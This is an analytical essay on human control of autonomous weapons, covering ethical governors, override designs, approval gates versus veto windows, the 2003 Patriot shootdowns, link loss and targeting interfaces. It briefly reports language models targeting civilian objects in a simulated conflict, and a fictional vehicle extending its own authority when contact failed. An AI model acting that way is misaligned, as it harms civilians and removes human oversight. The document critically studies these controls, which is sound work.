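Arkin paired the governor with a *responsibility advisor*, software that shows people what they are authorising and has them accept responsibility for it. Before a mission, the operator logs in with a military ID and the date of their last training, then chooses from missions that a commander has approved. The advisor displays each obligation in plain language, followed by related cases, then any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The operator must accept them one by one and type their name at the end.

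In the advisor's modest published test, an experimenter played a new user, and the group confirmed that the right warnings appeared. One scenario came from a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man, and the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners. The test did not examine whether real operators would read the warnings or act differently because of them. A ticked box probably means that a warning appeared, but the operator may not have thought about it.

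The advisor also handles overrides during the mission. With a *negative override*, a person stops an attack that the machine permits. Communications of the ACM quotes Arkin comparing it to "a big red button". With a *positive override*, a person insists on an attack that the machine forbids. Arkin and colleagues set out four combinations:

| Governor | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the attack | Does not override | No attack |
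| Forbids the attack | Overrides | Attack (positive override) |
| Permits the attack | Does not override | Attack |
| Permits the attack | Overrides | No attack (negative override) |

The two overrides need different safeguards because mistakes with them have different consequences. A mistaken stop usually means a missed opportunity, although it can also lead to deaths if the truck's rockets are real. A mistaken positive override can kill people whom a rule was protecting. Arkin and colleagues therefore let one operator stop an attack immediately, without first reading an explanation. Forcing an attack requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must acknowledge each rule the attack would violate, and the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities.

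Arkin and colleagues say of the positive override, which lets a person permit an attack the governor has forbidden, that "it may be wise to omit it entirely", so that the machine can err only by not firing. Omitting it seems the better choice, though there are two arguments for keeping it. The first is that a governor may wrongly forbid a lawful attack, for instance because its database lists a clinic that closed years ago and the enemy now launches rockets from the building. But people can correct the database, which leaves the check in force. The second comes from Michael Walzer, whom Arkin and colleagues cite, and who accepts that a leader may override the laws of war in the face of "imminent catastrophe". To allow for this, engineers would have to build a control for knowingly breaking the law.

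The table hides a practical danger. Arkin and colleagues write it as a single logical operation, "exclusive or", in which an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator sees a bus and presses the override to stop a strike. At the same instant, the governor detects the bus and withdraws its permission. The override would then reverse the withdrawal and allow the attack. The two-person rule ought to prevent this, but separate controls would be safer:

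Attack = (governor permits OR two people insist) AND NOT (operator stops)

Under this rule, a stop always wins. Engineers who leave out the positive override can simply delete the words "OR two people insist".

Armed forces can also overrule an automated check informally, as commanders reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. Arkin's safeguards would have required one person to acknowledge each warning, a second to agree to override it, and lawyers to be told immediately.

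### What software can check

Some limits are easy to code. Software can check whether a truck is inside a permitted area by comparing coordinates, and whether permission has expired by reading a clock. Unlike most officers, it does both as well at four in the morning as at noon.

No-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools and other protected places, are nearly as simple to check. Software can measure the distance from the target to every entry in a fraction of a second. But the result is only as accurate as the list, and the rules have exceptions. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to launch attacks and ignores a warning to stop. It makes sense for software to block every attack near a listed hospital and for people to consider the exceptions.

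Surrender is much harder to check. Under Arkin's procedure, if an identified target surrenders or is wounded, the robot should tell friendly forces to take a prisoner. That rule is easy to program, but surrender is hard to recognise, because a man who puts down his rifle may be giving up or may be tying his boot. Civilian status raises similar problems. A farmer may carry a gun to protect sheep, and the driver at the flour mill may not know what is in the crates.

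Proportionality is difficult to assess because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The governor's table compares them in advance, using five grades of importance and four of damage. But the advantage of destroying a rocket truck depends on whether the enemy has two left or two hundred, and that number may change during the day. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) holds that people must weigh a system's results in the current situation, usually with some form of human control.

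*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes how an autonomous weapon could run many simulations to calculate how much weight to give to protecting its own side and how much to proportionality. The machine would therefore set how much danger to civilians is acceptable in order to protect a soldier, a judgement the law expects from a commander.

A correct rule also gives the wrong answer when the software mislabels a target. If the rules permit attacks on munitions trucks but not on food supplies, and the software labels the flour truck "munitions transport", the governor will permit the attack and log that it followed every rule. Raising the certainty threshold helps only if the software's certainty estimates are realistic. The overconfident Air Force targeting program would have passed a threshold of 85 per cent.

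Overall accuracy can mislead as well. The simulated-command study assumes that its imaginary weapon needs a classifier with at least 88 per cent accuracy. If 20 of the 1,000 vehicles on the roads around the town were military, a classifier that was right 88 per cent of the time about both kinds would flag about 18 military vehicles and 118 civilian ones, so roughly seven in every eight flagged vehicles would be civilian. The study's rules of engagement also require positive identification, but in an autonomous weapon the software has to make that identification too.

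Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, thinks such problems make an ethical governor impossible. He draws on the logician A. N. Prior's argument that a formal system of moral reasoning would need a complete description of both the situation and the moral rules. Combat changes too quickly for anyone to describe the situation completely, so Fleischman concludes that computer scientists should condemn attempts to build an ethical governor.

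His argument is stronger against using software to permit attacks than against using it to block them. Software needs only one fact to block an attack, such as a hospital 50 metres from the target, so it can be useful with little other information. To permit an attack, it must establish that there is no reason against it, and any missing fact could be such a reason. Simple logic programs make this worse because they treat unrecorded facts as false. If no database records that the target is a school, the program treats "the target is a school" as false and never applies the prohibition on attacking schools. A governor is therefore reasonable for blocking attacks, but passing its checks shows only that a nomination has none of the problems somebody thought to record.

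### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept developing the governor, mostly for robots without weapons. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes a progression from Arkin's work to "consequence engines", which simulate each possible action's outcome before choosing one, and then to systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor of this last kind for robots that handle objects, combining a learned component that continuously estimates risk with written rules for checking compliance. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns social, legal and ethical rules into a formal model that a separate program enforces while the system runs.

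*Mechanical Conscience* criticises governors for judging only single actions or short plans. Its own design keeps a running total of how far a system has strayed from acceptable behaviour. Arkin's governor could approve ten attacks in a row, each with a taxi nearby and each rated "low", without counting how many taxis had been put at risk in total.

Language models give a new reason to keep the check separate from the software that proposes targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested off-the-shelf models on military decisions in a simulated conflict. Every model targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Newer models may do better, and an army would presumably adapt a model before using it. Still, the large spread means that an army's choice of model affects how often it breaks the rules. An independent check could at least catch attacks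 on listed sites.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent proposal for military use. A defence force would register each autonomous system and write its rules of engagement and mission plan as clauses that software can execute. Before the system acts, the software would allow the action, deny it, or escalate it to a named commander. Some kinds of attack would require permission from several officers. A chip inside the vehicle would enforce the clauses even without a radio link, and the system's authority would lapse at preset limits of area, time or target type.

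Escalation improves on Arkin's rule because doubtful cases can go to a person. Letting authority to attack expire is a sensible default for a machine that nobody can reach, but it cannot replace the duty to cancel an attack when a bus arrives within the permitted area and time. The data checks are weaker. The software would refuse intelligence whose origin or digital fingerprint failed a check. This would catch tampering, but an entry that had wrongly listed a school as a military site for ten years would still have a valid fingerprint.

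Blycha and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a fictional search-and-rescue drone. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions. The *ASIMOV* programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the work. None of these sources reports a field trial in which a governor stopped a real weapon from making a wrongful attack.

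### Deciding before the mission

If software cannot make the hard judgements and people are too slow to make them during an attack, people could make them earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt is concerned about both machines that act too fast for people to follow and machines that do so little for so long that people stop paying attention.

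A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow them. The directive would describe the system and the conditions in which it works, the missions and limits the commander authorises, the risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for what. Devitt holds that commanders can be responsible only if they choose freely, know enough and are able to do the job. A commander who was given only facts selected to secure a signature would not meet these conditions.

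Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification. She does not endorse any particular weapon. She also gives a strong reason for caution: medical directives often fail, because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations held in advance seldom cover what happens. Devitt answers that machines, unlike people, can have limited functions and will not change their minds about the agreement.

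That answer is only partly reassuring. A doctor who finds that a directive doesn't fit the patient's condition can stop and ask the family. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on a certain type of truck on the mill road between two and four in the morning, when only the enemy has been driving there. A week later, shelling forces the baker to collect flour at night in the same type of truck. The machine will attack him because his truck fits the authorisation, without stopping to ask the commander.

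Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, share Devitt's title but would give the machine more discretion. They start from mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to work out how to do it. In their view, meaningful human control assumes close supervision, which slows the machine down and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Meaningful human command would let a machine act on its own within the commander's intent. Devitt's directive lists bounded actions for different situations, but Hepworth and colleagues want a machine that can adapt to situations that aren't listed.

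In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, a robotic vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. A weapon that behaved in the same way would extend its own authority when nobody could stop it, and approval after an attack could not undo a death. Blycha and colleagues' rule that a machine's authority ends when it reaches a limit and cannot contact anyone is safer for lethal action.

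### Whether control lies in design

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro goes further and argues that control lies mainly in design. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives. When they see one, they have to judge whether it is a threat from its movements, the time of day and other weak clues. Santoro argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he argues, a frightened, tired soldier is unlikely to do better.

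Any method will miss some real threats and attack some harmless vans, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Santoro thinks armed forces should settle the balance beforehand, through doctrine, law and political accountability, rather than leave it to whoever is on duty. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual attacks. Responsibility would extend to designers, buyers and commanders, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

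Much of this is persuasive. Two reviewers in the same army shouldn't apply different standards of acceptable risk to the same van, and a last-second veto is a poor remedy for a bad classifier. But designers cannot foresee the facts of a particular attack. When they set the threshold a van must score above, they cannot know that one van will belong to a plumber driving his family out of town.

Novelty affects people and models differently. A soldier who meets something strange can hold fire without classifying it correctly. Noticing that the rules were not written for this case is enough. A model may give a strange van a label and a confident score unless its designers have found a way to make it abstain. Good designers will try to do that, but this again requires them to anticipate what "strange" will look like.

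Monitoring the whole system is useful, but it can reveal a pattern of wrongful attacks only after some of them have happened, and only if somebody finds out who died. The Minab strike came on the first day of the war, before there was any pattern to see.

In his strongest claim, Santoro rejects reliance only on an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Such an operator probably can't add much. Giving the operator more time and another source of information may solve this problem, and at the flour mill, a phone call to the baker might be enough.

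## Approval, time-limited veto and abort after launch

Suppose the reviewer phones the baker and nobody answers. While the phone rings, the reviewer has neither approved nor refused the attack, so what happens to the truck depends on whether engineers designed the system to wait for approval, to attack unless the reviewer vetoes in time, or to launch and let the reviewer abort afterwards.

Designers can place the human veto at three points. An approval gate blocks the attack until a person authorises it. With a veto window, a countdown starts once the software has nominated a target, and the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. After launch, a person can abort the attack by sending a signal that diverts or destroys the missile in flight.

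| Stop | Trigger | If nobody acts | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A person authorises the attack | No attack | No attack, provided the weapon cannot fire without the authorisation |
| Veto window | The countdown ends without a stop | Attack | Attack, unless engineers make the countdown halt when the link drops |
| Abort | A person sends a stop signal after launch | The weapon strikes | The weapon strikes, unless engineers have programmed it to divert when the link drops |

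Patriot, the American air-defence system with the "Confirm" button, has all three controls, as *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) shows. Operators use the button to approve a launch in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile already in the air.

### The stops on two scales of control

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation as part of their work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. In the version that researchers usually quote, the computer offers options at levels 2 to 4, narrowing them to a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level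 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards.

An approval gate is therefore level 5 and a veto window is level 6. They are only one step apart on the ten-step scale, but moving from approval to veto means that an operator's silence allows the action instead of blocking it.

Noel Sharkey's five levels include the same step between level 3, where a person must approve the program's target, and level 4, where a person has "restricted time to veto". Levels 1 and 2 also work as approval gates, since no attack starts until a person picks a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini reworded level 4 to cover any supervisor who can override the machine and abort the attack, which combines the veto window with the abort. Neither scale gives the abort its own level. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) instead requires a quick way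 to suspend an attack even at level 1, where a person has thought carefully about the target beforehand. This makes sense because the person could not have taken into account a bus that arrives after launch.

Sharkey considers level 4 unacceptable for two reasons, the first of which is psychological. People have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slow, deliberate one, and stress or hurry easily disrupts the slow one. When people reason fast, they settle on an answer without noticing that the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like an enemy when he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats, and a short countdown leaves little time to check.

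The other reason is legal. Humanitarian law requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to presume that they are. Under a veto window, the attack goes ahead if nobody resolves that doubt in time.

The psychological objection weakens as the window gets longer, because an hour gives a reviewer plenty of time to check for a problem. The legal objection is the better argument against veto windows in general because it applies however long the window is, since a reviewer can be asleep or cut off for an hour too.

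Sharkey also rejects level 3, citing an experiment with software for Tomahawk missiles in which operators tended to accept wrong recommendations. Requiring an operator's approval therefore does not ensure that the operator will catch a mistake.

### What silence costs

To separate the effect of silence from the effect of bad judgement, suppose a reviewer responds in time with probability r = 0.8 and, when responding, spots a wrong nomination with probability d = 0.7. These numbers are invented.

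Under a veto window, the only thing that prevents a wrong attack is a reviewer who both responds and spots the error. The probability that a wrong attack proceeds is:

1 − rd = 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44

Under an approval gate, a wrong attack proceeds only if the reviewer responds and misses the error:

r(1 − d) = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

The gap of 0.20 equals 1 − r, the probability that nobody answers, and doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill, d. If training raised d to 0.9, the two figures would fall to 0.28 and 0.08, but the gap would still be 0.20. Even if the reviewer never missed an error, a fifth of wrong attacks would go ahead under a veto window because nobody answered.

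The approval gate also has a military disadvantage, because it blocks the 20 per cent of rightful attacks for which nobody answers the request. If 90 of every 100 nominations are right, unanswered requests block 18 rightful attacks and two wrong ones, a ratio of nine to one. The ratio depends only on how often the software is right, so if 99 nominations in 100 were right, it would be 99 to one.

The better default therefore depends on how bad a wrong attack is compared with a missed one. An army that fails to attack a truck can usually nominate it again an hour later, so it loses some time and perhaps the chance to hit the truck. A crew that fails to shoot down an incoming missile gets no second chance, so a veto window is much easier to justify for missile defence than for attacks on trucks.

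The calculation assumes that r and d are the same under both designs, but a countdown might make people answer more often and less carefully. Reviewers also tend to leave nominations unanswered at the worst times. The Strategist points out that the people monitoring a weapon may be distracted, dead or flooded with data. If an army nominates 100 targets in a quiet hour and reviewers answer 80 per cent, a veto window lets 20 through without review. If it nominates 300 in a busy hour and reviewers answer 40 per cent, the window lets 180 through.

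### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is the official British summary of the first shootdown.

Early on 23 March local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because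 of a power failure that its cockpit did not indicate.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules for self-defence and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The crew could have waited, and according to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. Consulting others would have been harder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact with headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, which here refers to being cut off from headquarters, not to automatic firing.

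Accounts of Patriot's operating mode differ. CNAS (2016), a Washington think tank, reports that Patriot needed human approval for each shot, which fits the British description of a crew deciding whether to fire. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) says that the United States used Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars. Both may be right, because Hawley mentions an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, and the computer had misclassified the Tornado as another kind of missile.

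If CNAS is right, the approval gate worked as its engineers intended, and a person responded in time but wrongly approved the launch, which is the 0.24 in the calculation. If the crew had done nothing, the Tornado would probably have landed safely. Sharkey blames both shootdowns on the demands of a fast veto, but the Tornado case better supports his objection to bare approval.

Commanders then improvised what was in effect an approval gate by ordering the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

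It failed on 2 April, when radar interference created a false track of an incoming ballistic missile and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at any threat on the system, and one fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker probably found a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby, whose pilot became the third person to die.

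The same command both readied the launcher and authorised the shot, so the director opened a veto window without realising it. Operators will not use the veto if they do not know that the countdown has begun. An approval gate needs a separate action for firing and a display that prominently shows the current mode.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the board was judging with hindsight. He doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an F/A-18. To abort in time, an operator who has mistaken an aircraft for a missile has to discover the mistake while the interceptor is still in flight, often from the same screen that caused it.

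In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army instead taught them to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Engineers had earlier adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it was unlikely to encounter friendly aircraft such as a returning Tornado.

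Conditions in Iraq were very different, with nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement (Defense Science Board, 2005). The Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's largely automatic protocol a poor match for those conditions and recommended more control by operators.

Patriot fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles killed anybody or did any damage. After the second shootdown of a friendly aircraft, the Air Force required its own specific approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight".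 The requirement prevented further shootdowns of friendly aircraft. It would also have let some ballistic missiles through, but luckily Patriot had no more to stop in that campaign.

### The last moment for an abort

If a bus arrives at the target after launch, only an abort can prevent the strike, and an abort is possible for only part of the flight.

Suppose a missile flies towards the truck from 10 kilometres away at 250 metres a second, so the flight takes 40 seconds. A bus pulls up. The operator needs four seconds to recognise it and press the button. The video and the abort command need another second between them to travel and be processed. The missile then has to turn far enough to land in a field 250 metres to one side. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the pull of gravity, the turn takes:

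√(2 × 250 ÷ 20) = 5 seconds

The abort takes ten seconds in total. If the bus arrives in the last quarter of the flight, when the missile is less than 2.5 kilometres away, the operator cannot abort in time. A launch from further away gives the operator longer to notice the bus, but it also gives the bus longer to arrive, and the last ten seconds are still too late for an abort. A slow drone that can climb away needs much less time.

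Distance also delays the signal. A relay through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way, during which this missile covers more than 60 metres. Most direct radio links need a fairly clear path, so a drone can lose contact when it drops behind a hill or a row of houses, which usually happens near the target. Enemies also tend to put jammers, which drown out radio signals, close to whatever they want to protect. The link is therefore most likely to fail when the operator has the closest view of the target and the best reason to change their mind.

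### Losing the link

Engineers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of Global Hawk, a large US Air Force drone that lands itself at an emergency airfield. A small attack drone with ten minutes of battery left may not reach an airfield, but it could come down in a field that planners chose before launch.

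A stricter design would require the weapon to receive a repeated "still authorised" signal throughout its flight and divert if the signal stopped. This would extend the approval gate almost to impact. But an enemy could then defeat these weapons by jamming the signal, so armies have a strong incentive to build weapons that continue the attack when they lose it.

Crews on the ground can also lose contact with the superiors who authorise them to fire. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts, who draw partly on Iranian official statements, write that the operator tried to get authorisation but could not reach his superiors because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. The crew had been warned of cruise missiles and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar, and they fired without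 authorisation.

The procedure evidently required the crew to ask for permission, but the launcher could fire without it. A physical lock that prevented this would have saved the airliner. If the target had been a real cruise missile, however, the lock would have left the crew unable to shoot it down. This is the most painful kind of case among the 20 per cent of rightful attacks that are lost.

Jamming in Ukraine has increased the appeal of drones that can finish an attack without a link to an operator. Some automate only the final approach, so an operator locks the drone on to a particular truck and the drone homes in on it after the link drops. The operator chose the target but can no longer abort if a bus pulls up beside it. Other drones search for a type of target by themselves, and one of these could attack a baker's truck because it is the same model as a military truck.

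Public evidence of drones killing without a person selecting the victim is recent and thin. Besides the 2024 attack near Bakhmut, Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing in November 2026, describes an attack in Zaporizhzhia the previous July. A Russian drone guided by experimental AI was on its way to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station when it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

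This seems to have been a failure of flying more than of target recognition. A pilot with a working link might have seen the roof and pulled up, but the drone had no link to a pilot, so no one could veto or abort the attack after launch.

Two incidents cannot show how common such attacks are or how often they go wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that on jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. An army may therefore never learn how many of the drones it sends on these missions hit the wrong target.

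### Strict control with agreed exceptions

No single form of human control suits every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise two proposals that would apply one rule to all of them. A ban on all autonomy would rule out Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming shells and rockets and have caused little controversy. The Dutch government's approach, which treats human control at the planning stage as enough, would let a weapon search for targets over a town long after the planners' information had gone out of date.

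Their alternative starts with strict control and allows looser control only where states have agreed on an exception. Each exception is an if-then rule. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control.

| Level of control | When the model allows it |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2: a person selects the target or chooses from several | By default |
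| 3: a person approves the program's target | When people selected the target during planning and only need to confirm that nothing has changed, or in places without civilians, such as parts of the high seas |
| 4: a person can veto or abort | For defence against objects such as incoming missiles, in a sufficiently predictable setting |
| 5: no further human involvement | Not allowed, unless the area and time are so limited that each targeting decision clearly traces back to a person |

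Weapons that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm are less predictable, which is a reason to prefer levels 1 and 2.

The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn on a map. The operator has to believe there are valid targets in the box, but the missile picks which one to hit, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for it. An early version had only this mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

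Their exception for missile defence agrees with the silence calculation, because failing to stop an incoming rocket can kill many people, while mistakenly shooting at something with nobody aboard does little harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini had earlier suggested, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, level 4 for systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, which could have covered a gun that shoots at attackers on foot. The later version limits the exception to defence against objects.

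Patriot shows why even the narrower wording needs care. It was used in 2003 to stop missiles, so its purpose would qualify it for level 4. But it shot down two crewed aircraft, and the computer had classified both engagements as missile defence. An exception should therefore account for what a weapon might mistake for its target as well as what it is meant to hit. Iraq was also not a predictable setting, with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which would have made the setting more predictable.

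The model is politically weak because it relies on states to agree on each exception, and states that already own such weapons have little reason to stop using them while they wait. "Defensive" can also be interpreted broadly, since an army can put a gun beside its most forward position and say the gun is defending it.

### Defaults, limits and renewed approval

For an attack on the truck, the safe default is no attack. If the reviewer stays silent or the link fails before approval, the weapon should be unable to fire. If the link fails after launch, the weapon should divert to a place that planners have already checked, as long as there is time to turn. Defence against missiles can justify the opposite default, firing unless a human vetoes the attack, but only while the conditions that justify it hold. If friendly aircraft enter the area, the system should return to requiring approval.

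A weapon that nobody can reach also needs limits on how long and how widely it may search. Suppose civilian vehicles pass the mill at random, on average one every 20 minutes. The probability that at least one turns up during t minutes without supervision is:

1 − e^(−t/20)

That is 5 per cent for one minute, 22 per cent for five minutes and 95 per cent for an hour. Israel's Harpy NG, a drone that hunts for enemy radars, can search for up to nine hours. Area has a similar effect. Doubling the search radius quadruples the ground covered and, if traffic is evenly spread, the number of civilian vehicles in it.

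Approval should also lapse when the facts behind it change. The system can record that the reviewer approved an attack on this truck, in the mill yard, with nobody else within 100 metres. If the truck drives off and parks beside the bus stop, the system should withdraw the approval and ask again. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the system must not attack, or the approval gate becomes a veto window partway through. The same principle would have helped the Tornado if the system had required the air-defence crew to hold fire until its classification of the aircraft had stayed the same for a set time, although a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could not have waited long.

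Automatic renewal can respond only to changes that a sensor picks up. If the baker calls back to say that the crates hold flour, nothing on the screen will change, so the reviewer must be able to withdraw approval directly. If the missile is already in the air, the call has to come well before the last ten seconds for the reviewer to have time to abort.

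## What the reviewer sees and how the screen steers the decision

Most reviewers know the truck or the mill only through a screen, whose designers have already decided which facts come first and how many clicks it takes to reach the others.

Public demonstrations of Maven show something of current practice. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion article, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief showing how to move a detection into a targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". Those clicks only start the planning of a strike, but approval can be almost as quick. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by the defence publisher Janes, reports that in trials a soldier on the ground approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on. A Palantir representative also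 described sending a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, after which the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. The pilot has the last chance to refuse, perhaps with less evidence than anyone earlier in the chain.

### The screen for the truck

A reviewer's screen might show an image, a map, a label, a confidence score, an estimate of civilian harm, a countdown and some buttons. Each is useful but can also push the reviewer towards approval.

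The image shows a grey truck from above, inside a yellow box. It gives the truck's shape and position, but the roof hides the crates and the driver. If the software crops the picture tightly, the bus stop 80 metres away is outside the frame. The box also draws the eye to the truck and away from whoever is standing by the wall. The reviewer should be able to zoom out with one movement and replay the last few minutes.

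The map shows the truck's route and what lies around it. In the Maven demonstration, users could switch types of data on and off. If somebody has switched off the layer of clinics and schools to tidy the map, the area looks to the reviewer as if it has none. Red symbols also influence the decision by marking the truck as an enemy before the reviewer has decided whether it is one.

The label "munitions transport" is the software's inference, but it looks like an observation and leaves out the second-best guess. A reviewer who has read it will tend to look for features that fit, such as a heavy load, even though a truck full of flour has the same features.

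The estimate of civilian harm reads "0–1, within limits". It excludes any workers inside the mill whom the sensors have not detected. It also depends on the label being right. If the truck belongs to a baker, the driver is a civilian whom the estimate has left out. A green "within limits" badge makes matters worse by presenting a judgement about proportionality as a test that the strike has passed.

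The countdown reads 02:00 in red, with no indication of what happens at zero. The drone might run short of fuel, the truck might leave, or the weapon might fire. A reviewer who doesn't know which will probably assume that waiting is dangerous. The message "Drone leaves in two minutes; no attack without your approval" would be longer but much less alarming.

The "Approve" button is large, green and preselected, so pressing Enter approves the strike with the weapon the software ranked first. To refuse, the reviewer has to open a menu, choose a reason, type a comment and confirm. The reviewer is free to do either, but approving takes one action and refusing takes four. Finding a reason to refuse takes further work, since the informant's report of seeing flour is three clicks away in another window.

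Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that interfaces which hide uncertainty or restrict overrides make human intervention more symbolic than substantive. Simplifying the screen will not necessarily help. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that people can mistake the demand for clear interfaces for a demand for simple ones. Many specialists she cites think that a simplified display only hides a system's complexity from its users. The reviewer needs the few facts that could change the decision, including those against the strike, and a quick way to reach the rest, rather than everything crowded on to one page.

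### What 94 per cent means

The remaining element is the confidence score, which is 94 per cent. A hurried reviewer could easily mistake it for a 94 per cent chance that the attack is right, or even lawful.

The score may apply only to the label "truck". Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck can be identified on camera by its shape, but whether it is a military objective depends on what it carries and for whom, which can change from one delivery to the next.

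Suppose there is a 94 per cent chance that the object is a truck. If it is, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is carrying rockets, and if it is carrying rockets, a 90 per cent chance that a strike would not cause excessive civilian harm. The chance that all three hold is:

0.94 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.42

Whether the attack is lawful also depends on whether the attacker took feasible precautions and acted reasonably on the information available, so even 42 per cent is not the probability that it is lawful. A commander can lawfully hit the wrong truck after checking carefully, but can also break the law by attacking without any checks, even if the truck turns out to be the right one.

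The score may not be a reliable probability. Engineers call a score *calibrated* if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 940 of every 1,000 detections scored at 94 per cent are correct. They can find this out only by checking detections against what was actually there. Without that check, a higher score means only that the image looks more like the training examples.

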